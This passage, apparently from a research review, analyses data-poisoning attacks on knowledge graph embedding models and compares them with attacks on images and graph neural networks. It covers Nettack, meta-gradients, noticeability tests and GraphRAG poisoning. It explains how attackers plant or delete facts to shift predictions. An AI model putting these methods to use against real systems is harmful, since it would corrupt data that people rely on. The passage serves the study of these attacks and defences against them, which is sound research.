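Few experiments test attacks that promote a false fact. Zhang and colleagues included promotion in their threat model but tested only degrading, and most later work on the standard benchmarks did the same. Scorpius, MaSS and the federated attack are exceptions, but they use different set-ups and measures of success. An experiment that promoted and degraded facts in the same graph, with the same budget, would show which is easier.

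The usual test graphs are far smaller than Freebase, although the CRIAGE and ROAR experiments included larger ones. Size is probably less of an obstacle for attackers than for researchers. An attack based on cosine similarity only compares the target with its neighbouring facts, so its running time depends on the size of the neighbourhood rather than the whole graph. Other methods scale less well. On WN18, Bhardwaj and colleagues needed about 1.7 hours to choose composition additions against ConvE by soft truth scores, compared with 38 seconds or less when they chose the decoys by rank or cosine distance. Researchers also have to retrain the victim model to test any attack, which takes a lot of compute on a large graph.

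Most of the models in these experiments are also old. TransE dates from 2013, DistMult from 2015, ComplEx from 2016 and ConvE from 2018. Bhardwaj and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that older models remain competitive when carefully tuned and so are good candidates for production systems. Zhao and colleagues included two graph neural networks and two rule learners, and Guo tested MaSS against RotatE. The results for older models may not carry over to systems that also use text, because an entity's description may still imply a deleted triple.

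The threat would be different for inductive models, which can make predictions about entities absent from training. The attacks in the table assume a fixed set of entities, and both 2021 papers removed test triples with unseen entities so that no attack would introduce a new one. Against an inductive model, Karl could open a new account and let the system compute its vector from a few facts that he controls, with few honest facts to offset them.

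The attack experiments also leave out time. In a temporal knowledge graph, each fact carries a date, so an attacker could change when Karl owned an account and leave the rest of the fact true. Even an ordinary graph changes between the attack and the next training run. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* treats adaptation to such changes as a separate part of resilience and finds that most existing work concentrates on robustness. The attack experiments keep everything except the edits fixed, so they don't show whether a planted fact still works after a month of legitimate additions.

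Edits can also affect each other. Experimenters usually apply the edits for all targets together and retrain once, so an edit meant for one target may strengthen or weaken the attack on another. Attacking 100 targets separately would take 100 training runs, or about 25 hours at the 15 minutes per run that Lawrence and colleagues reported for FB15k-237. Edits against the same target can interact too, but attacks with larger budgets mostly ignore this because they score facts largely one at a time.

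Betz and colleagues averaged their results over five runs. The results from the 2019 experiments, both 2021 papers and LLMAtKGE are single figures without a measure of spread. This matters little for a fall from 0.99 to 0.24, but many of the claimed improvements on FB15k-237 are differences of 0.01 to 0.05. Repeating each comparison with different seeds and the same targets would show which of these improvements are real.

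Few experiments test an attack against a defence that the attacker knows about. Scorpius accounts for a plausibility filter, and Guo tested one adaptive attack on his vote among models. In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggested another defence, an ensemble of models with different scoring functions. Existing results suggest that how well it protects would depend on which models it includes. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, AnyBURL's deletions on WN18RR lowered MRR to 0.31 or less for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE, but only to 0.54 for TransE. AnyBURL doesn't use the victim's vectors, so the same deletion could work against all three multiplicative models at once, and an ensemble of those three would probably add little protection. Including TransE might help more, but its poor accuracy on symmetric relations would limit its value for the facts that are easiest to attack.

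## Why these attacks have been studied less than attacks on images and graph neural networks

Researchers who attack KGE models often describe their subject as neglected. Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote in 2021 that it had "received little attention". Such remarks are weak evidence of neglect, because most authors have a reason to present their topic as new, and similar remarks appear in the larger fields. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024), a paper on graph neural networks, says that researchers have paid little attention to understanding the attack methods themselves.

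### How much smaller is the literature?

Surveys suggest that attacks on KGE models have been studied less than attacks on graph neural networks. In her 2022 thesis, Bhardwaj cites four surveys of attacks on machine learning for graphs, and notes that this research concentrates on undirected graphs and on architectures that don't scale to large knowledge graphs. For KGE models, she found only three earlier studies comparable to her own attacks, and one of those proposed a way to explain predictions. Sharma, Kouagou and Ngonga Ngomo left graph neural networks out of *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* because that literature is "quite vast" and would have made their survey much longer.

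Research on attacks against graph neural networks had only a short head start over research on attacks against knowledge graph embeddings, which explains little of the gap between them. When Zhang and colleagues published their attack on knowledge graph embeddings in 2019, they could cite only a handful of attacks on graph learning, all from 2018. Image attacks had a longer lead, with well-known work from 2014.

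There is no reliable count of how much less these attacks have been studied. Sharma and colleagues searched Google Scholar, arXiv and the computer science index DBLP up to 23 September 2024, and found 8 papers by title and 18 by main text for the phrase "robustness of knowledge graph embedding models". But none of their search phrases mentioned attacks or poisoning, and they ran no matching search for images or graph neural networks. Their discussion of attacks also omits RATA, the AnyBURL attack and the federated attack, all of which had appeared by then.

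A fair comparison would use the same search terms and database for all three fields, and would divide the number of attack papers by the number of all papers on that type of model. Without this division, a small number of attack papers might only mean that fewer people work on KGE models.

Sharma and colleagues also state in their abstract that research on KGE models has so far focused on adversarial attacks and left other kinds of resilience unexplored. This compares topics within KGE research, so it could be true even if the literature on attacks on KGE models is tiny compared with that on attacks on images.

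However, their own review doesn't support it well. They state in a later section that existing work mainly aims to make KGE models resilient to noise. They discuss ten papers on coping with noisy graphs and eight on attacks, one of which tests random changes. They found only one defence against attacks, which trains the model on generated false triples and compares predictions from different subgraphs. Their review does support the view that adaptation to changing data has been studied even less than attacks.

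### Changing a photograph and changing a fact

Attacks on image classifiers are easy to run because the attacker can alter the input to a finished model. The fast gradient sign method, a standard early attack, computes how the model's loss L changes with each pixel and moves every pixel slightly in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂L/∂x)

A photograph with 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. If the gradient has an average size of 0.001 per value, changing every value by 0.004 in the direction of its gradient raises the loss by about 0.6. Nobody would see this change, which is roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The attacker needs only one gradient calculation and can check the result immediately.

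An attacker can make a pixel in an image slightly brighter, but can't make a similarly small change to a KGE model's query. A query consists of an entity's name and a relation, and the model uses the name to look up a row in its table of vectors. Replacing one name with another, such as Karl with Bob, produces a different query. Bhardwaj therefore considers test-time attacks on KGE models unrealistic. The attacker has to change the training graph instead, and the experimenter has to retrain the model to learn whether the attack worked.

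This explains the gap with images well, but the gap with graph neural networks much less well. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) also calls test-time attacks unrealistic for its task, node classification. In that task, a model learns from the whole graph, including the nodes it will later have to label, so changing the graph also changes the training data. The paper's attack, Nettack, had to work after retraining, just as attacks on KGE models do.

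### How Nettack avoids retraining for every edit

One of Nettack's tasks is to make a model assign the wrong topic to a chosen paper in a citation graph. The victim is a graph convolutional network, which predicts a paper's topic from its own words and those of the papers it links to:

softmax(Â σ(Â X W₁) W₂)

X records which words each paper contains, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. Multiplying by Â, a scaled table of the graph's links, mixes each paper's data with its neighbours'. The formula does this twice, so papers up to two links away affect the prediction.

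Nettack replaces this model with a simpler surrogate that drops σ and merges the weights into one matrix W:

softmax(Â² X W)

The attacker trains the surrogate once on the clean graph and then holds W fixed. For every link it could add or remove, Nettack calculates how far the change would raise the score of the highest-scoring wrong topic above that of the right one. It makes the best change, recalculates and repeats until the budget runs out. It can change words in the same way. The experimenters train the real model on the altered graph only after the attack is finished.

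In a simplified example, the model takes a plain average of a paper's score and its neighbours' scores once. Positive scores are evidence that a paper is about theory, and negative scores are evidence that it is about neural networks. The target scores 2 on its own words, and its two neighbours score 1 and 0. The average is 1, so the model labels the target as theory. Linking it to a paper that scores −5 lowers the average to (2 + 1 + 0 − 5)/4, or −0.5, and the label changes. Linking it to a paper that scores −2 instead would lower the average only to 0.25, so the label would stay the same.

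Nettack can calculate the effect of an edit while holding the trained parameters fixed because Â, the table of links, is part of the graph neural network's prediction formula. DistMult scores a triple as Σ hᵢrᵢtᵢ, which doesn't include the table of links. The graph affects this score only through the training that produced the three vectors, so an attacker who held the trained parameters fixed would see no effect from any edit.

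The general idea still carried over to CRIAGE, which also avoids retraining by holding most of the model fixed, but lets the tail's vector move and estimates how far. Zügner and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, which alter the target node, from "influencer" attacks, which alter other nodes. A year later, Zhang and colleagues divided their attacks on KGE models in much the same way.

The lookup argument also doesn't apply to some models that predict missing facts, such as R-GCN, a graph neural network whose formula includes the links. Bhardwaj left such models out of her thesis, arguing that they don't scale to knowledge graphs of practical size. Zhao and colleagues later ran R-GCN and CompGCN on the standard benchmarks, so experiments on graphs of that size are feasible.

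### Taking a gradient through training

Nettack treats W as fixed, even though retraining will change it. Zügner and Günnemann account for this change in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019), with an attack that aims to lower accuracy over the whole graph. They treat the table of links as a hyperparameter, a setting normally fixed before training. They then calculate the meta-gradient, which is how a small change to the table would affect the attacker's loss after training.

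For example, suppose a model has a single parameter θ that starts at 0, one link has strength g, and the training loss is ½(θ − g)². Each training step moves θ halfway to g, so θ is 0.5g after one step and 0.75g after two. The derivative of the trained θ with respect to g is therefore 0.75, which lets the attacker predict the effect of strengthening the link without training a second model. In a real network, software applies the same chain of derivatives to many more steps and parameters.

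Links are either present or absent, so the attacker can't follow the gradient in small steps and instead uses it to score which links to add or remove. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), changing 5% of the links in the Citeseer citation graph raised the error rate to over 30%. The review doesn't give the clean graph's error rate alongside this figure, so it doesn't show how much of the error the attack caused.

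Meta-gradients also have weaknesses. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* reports that attacks using them concentrate their edits around the training nodes. Attacks that flip links by projected gradient descent, without meta-gradients, don't show this bias.

Bhardwaj argues that gradients can't be used to select edits for knowledge graph embedding (KGE) models because these models look up each entity in a table. An image, or a graph neural network's table of links, passes through the network's calculations, so software can trace a gradient back to it. A KGE model only uses an entity's ID to find its row of numbers, such as row 17 for entity 17. The gradient reaches the numbers in that row but not the facts that shaped them during training.

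There seems to be a way around this. An attacker could give each fact i a weight wᵢ in the training loss:

L = Σ wᵢ Lᵢ

Facts in the graph have weight 1, and candidate additions have weight 0. The trained vectors depend on these weights, so the attacker can calculate how the target's score would change if a weight changed. Influence functions already estimate this derivative, assuming training has converged. So although the lookup table prevents researchers from reusing graph neural network code directly, it doesn't rule out the underlying calculation.

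Storage is a more serious obstacle. Tracing gradients back through training normally requires storing the parameters at every step. A 200-dimensional model of FB15k-237 has about 2.9 million entity parameters, or 11.6 MB at four bytes each, so 10,000 steps would take about 116 GB. Bhardwaj describes methods from other fields that reduce this by tracing only some of the steps or by reconstructing them in reverse. It isn't clear that the extra work would produce better attacks, since influence functions did no better than cosine similarity against DistMult and ComplEx in the 2021 experiments.

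### The size of a knowledge graph as a tensor

Bhardwaj also objects that a gradient over every possible fact would be too large to compute. An ordinary graph needs one node-by-node matrix, but a knowledge graph's tensor contains one for each relation. The next table gives the tensor's size when every absent fact is stored as a zero.

| Graph | Nodes or entities | Relations | Entries | Memory at four bytes per entry |
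|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-relation citation graph | 2,708 | 1 | 7.3 million | 29 MB |
| WN18RR | 40,943 | 11 | 18.4 billion | 74 GB |
| FB15k-237 | 14,541 | 237 | 50.1 billion | 200 GB |
| FB15k | 14,951 | 1,345 | 301 billion | 1.2 TB |

The FB15k-237 training graph contains only 272,115 of the 50 billion possible facts, so it is easy to store. The difficulty is that an attacker could add any of the missing facts and would want a gradient for each of them.

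Memory is much less of a problem for other kinds of attack. To delete facts, the attacker only needs gradients for existing facts, which would fill about 1 MB. A targeted attack that adds facts about Karl or Joe has about 14 million candidates, whose gradients would fill 55 MB, only about twice the size of the citation graph. The memory problem applies mainly to untargeted additions across a whole knowledge graph, and most published attacks on KGE models are targeted.

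Graph neural network researchers would have the same problem on a large graph. With a million nodes, even a single-relation table would take up 4 TB. They made progress partly by working on small graphs, such as the three in the Nettack experiments, which have between 1,222 and 2,810 nodes. KGE researchers could also have started with small graphs, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did when they checked CRIAGE's estimates on Nations and Kinship.

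### What counts as an unnoticeable change to a fact?

Image researchers can limit how much each pixel changes and then look at the picture to see whether the change is noticeable. Graphs have no such simple check, so Zügner and colleagues designed two tests of whether Nettack's changes are noticeable.

One test compares the number of links per node before and after an edit. In many real networks, this number roughly follows a power law, with most nodes having few links and a small number having very many. Nettack fits a power law to the graph before and after the edit, and accepts the edit only if a statistic measuring the difference between the two stays below 0.004. This threshold is deliberately strict, since 95% of pairs of samples from the same distribution would fail.

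The other test limits which words Nettack may add to a paper. It uses the chance of reaching a new word by starting at one of the paper's existing words, chosen at random, and moving to a random word that has appeared with it in some paper. Suppose the paper contains just two words, "neural", which has appeared with 4 other words, and "method", which has appeared with 100. If "bayesian" has appeared with both, the chance of reaching it is ½(1/4 + 1/100), or 0.13. If "david" has appeared only with "method", its chance is 0.005. Nettack requires at least half the highest possible chance, here 0.065, so it could add "bayesian" but not "david". When Nettack attacked papers on neural networks in the actual experiments, the words it added included "bayesian" with this test and "david" without it.

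The link test would be almost useless for a knowledge graph. Replacing (Karl, owns, Account42) with (Karl, owns, Titanic) leaves Karl with the same number of facts and barely affects the distribution, but anyone who reads the new fact will doubt it. A version of the word test might work better. It could allow a new fact about Karl only if its relation often occurs with those he already has. It would also need to check the entity at the other end.

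KGE researchers haven't agreed on how to measure whether an attack is noticeable. Bhardwaj acknowledges that her attacks rely only on a small budget to stay unnoticed, and suggests designing future attacks to meet a stricter requirement. RATA uses plausibility scores and MaSS uses semantic constraints, so their results aren't directly comparable.

The lack of an agreed measure probably hasn't held the field back much. None of these authors blames it for the shortage of attacks, and Zügner and colleagues published Nettack without one. The lack of a common standard probably hinders comparison of results more than it discourages people from starting research.

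### Rankings, code and access to real systems

Researchers usually rank KGE models by their accuracy on clean test sets, so the designer of a new model gains little by testing it against attacks. Bhardwaj calls for evaluations that also measure robustness. Much of the effort to improve evaluation has instead gone into checking whether reported gains in accuracy are real. She cites a 2017 study by Kadlec and colleagues, who found that well-tuned simple models could beat newer ones, and a 2020 study by Sun and colleagues, who traced some strong results to the way programs handled tied scores. A model that gives every entity the same score gets a perfect result if the program ranks the true answer first among ties.

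Competing for higher accuracy rankings may have taken time that researchers could have spent on attacks, but this is an inference. Image classifiers and graph neural networks are also ranked by accuracy, so rankings alone can't explain why attacks on them have been studied more.

A shortage of code is a more plausible factor for the early years. Zügner and colleagues released Nettack's code with their paper, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) combined a review of the field with a software tool and new experiments, so newcomers could start from working attacks. For KGE models, Bhardwaj had to rewrite the 2019 direct attack from scratch. But since 2021 her group's code has offered several attacks in one place, and Betz and colleagues built on it, so a shortage of code can't explain why the literature stayed small after that.

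Researchers also have few real systems to test. Bhardwaj lists Google, Microsoft, Amazon, LinkedIn and Bloomberg among the companies that use knowledge graphs, but a company can use a graph for search without using a KGE model to predict missing facts, and outsiders can't easily tell which companies use one. The studies of poisoned texts and query systems report no attack on a deployed KGE system. This makes it harder to argue that the threat is urgent. There is still some industry interest in the subject. Accenture Labs helped fund Bhardwaj's thesis, and she names Accenture as a company that uses knowledge graphs in financial services.

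The need to retrain best explains the gap with images, but the gap with graph neural networks is harder to explain. The lookup table and the number of possible additions forced KGE researchers to design new methods, which probably slowed them down at first. But they had workable methods by 2021, and the fastest choose their edits in less than a second. The size of the research community may matter more than any technical obstacle, but nobody has measured it well enough to tell.

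### Where attention has gone since 2025

PLM-Attack and LLMAtKGE appeared in 2025, and Memariani and colleagues have since studied attacks guided by plausibility scores, but a few groups still produce much of the research on KGE attacks. Bhardwaj's group wrote both 2021 attack papers that later studies use for comparison, and Sharma, the first author of the resilience survey, has co-written several of the recent papers.

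Other researchers now study the poisoning of GraphRAG systems, which answer questions from graphs built out of documents. These attacks have the practical advantage that they can be tested without retraining entity vectors. The attacker changes some text, the system rebuilds its graph, and the experimenter asks a question. However, no count shows that this topic has drawn researchers away from KGE models.

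An attack that works on a GraphRAG system may not work on a KGE model, and vice versa. Suppose an attacker plants a sentence claiming that Karl works with Alice. A GraphRAG system might retrieve that link and repeat it when someone asks about Karl's colleagues. A KGE model would treat the link as one training fact among many, so the link would shift Karl's and Alice's vectors only slightly, and Joe might stay at the top of the ranking.

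The method in *KEPo*, which presents a false claim as newer than a true one, is especially unlikely to work on KGE models. A standard KGE model has no dates for its facts, so it cannot give newer ones more weight. If both claims enter the graph, the model trains on both.

The attack on pronouns in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* may be more relevant. If the extraction program no longer links "he" to Karl, a true fact about Karl may never enter the graph. For a KGE model, this would have the same effect as an adversarial deletion, which outsiders usually can't make directly. However, the attacker would need to alter an existing document, and other documents might still supply the fact.

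Researchers could test this by extracting one graph from the original documents and another from the altered ones, then training the same KGE model on each. They would need to map the relations to a fixed list before training, because GraphRAG systems often describe them in free text. If the rank of a chosen fact changed more than it does from retraining alone, that would show that the attack also works on link prediction.
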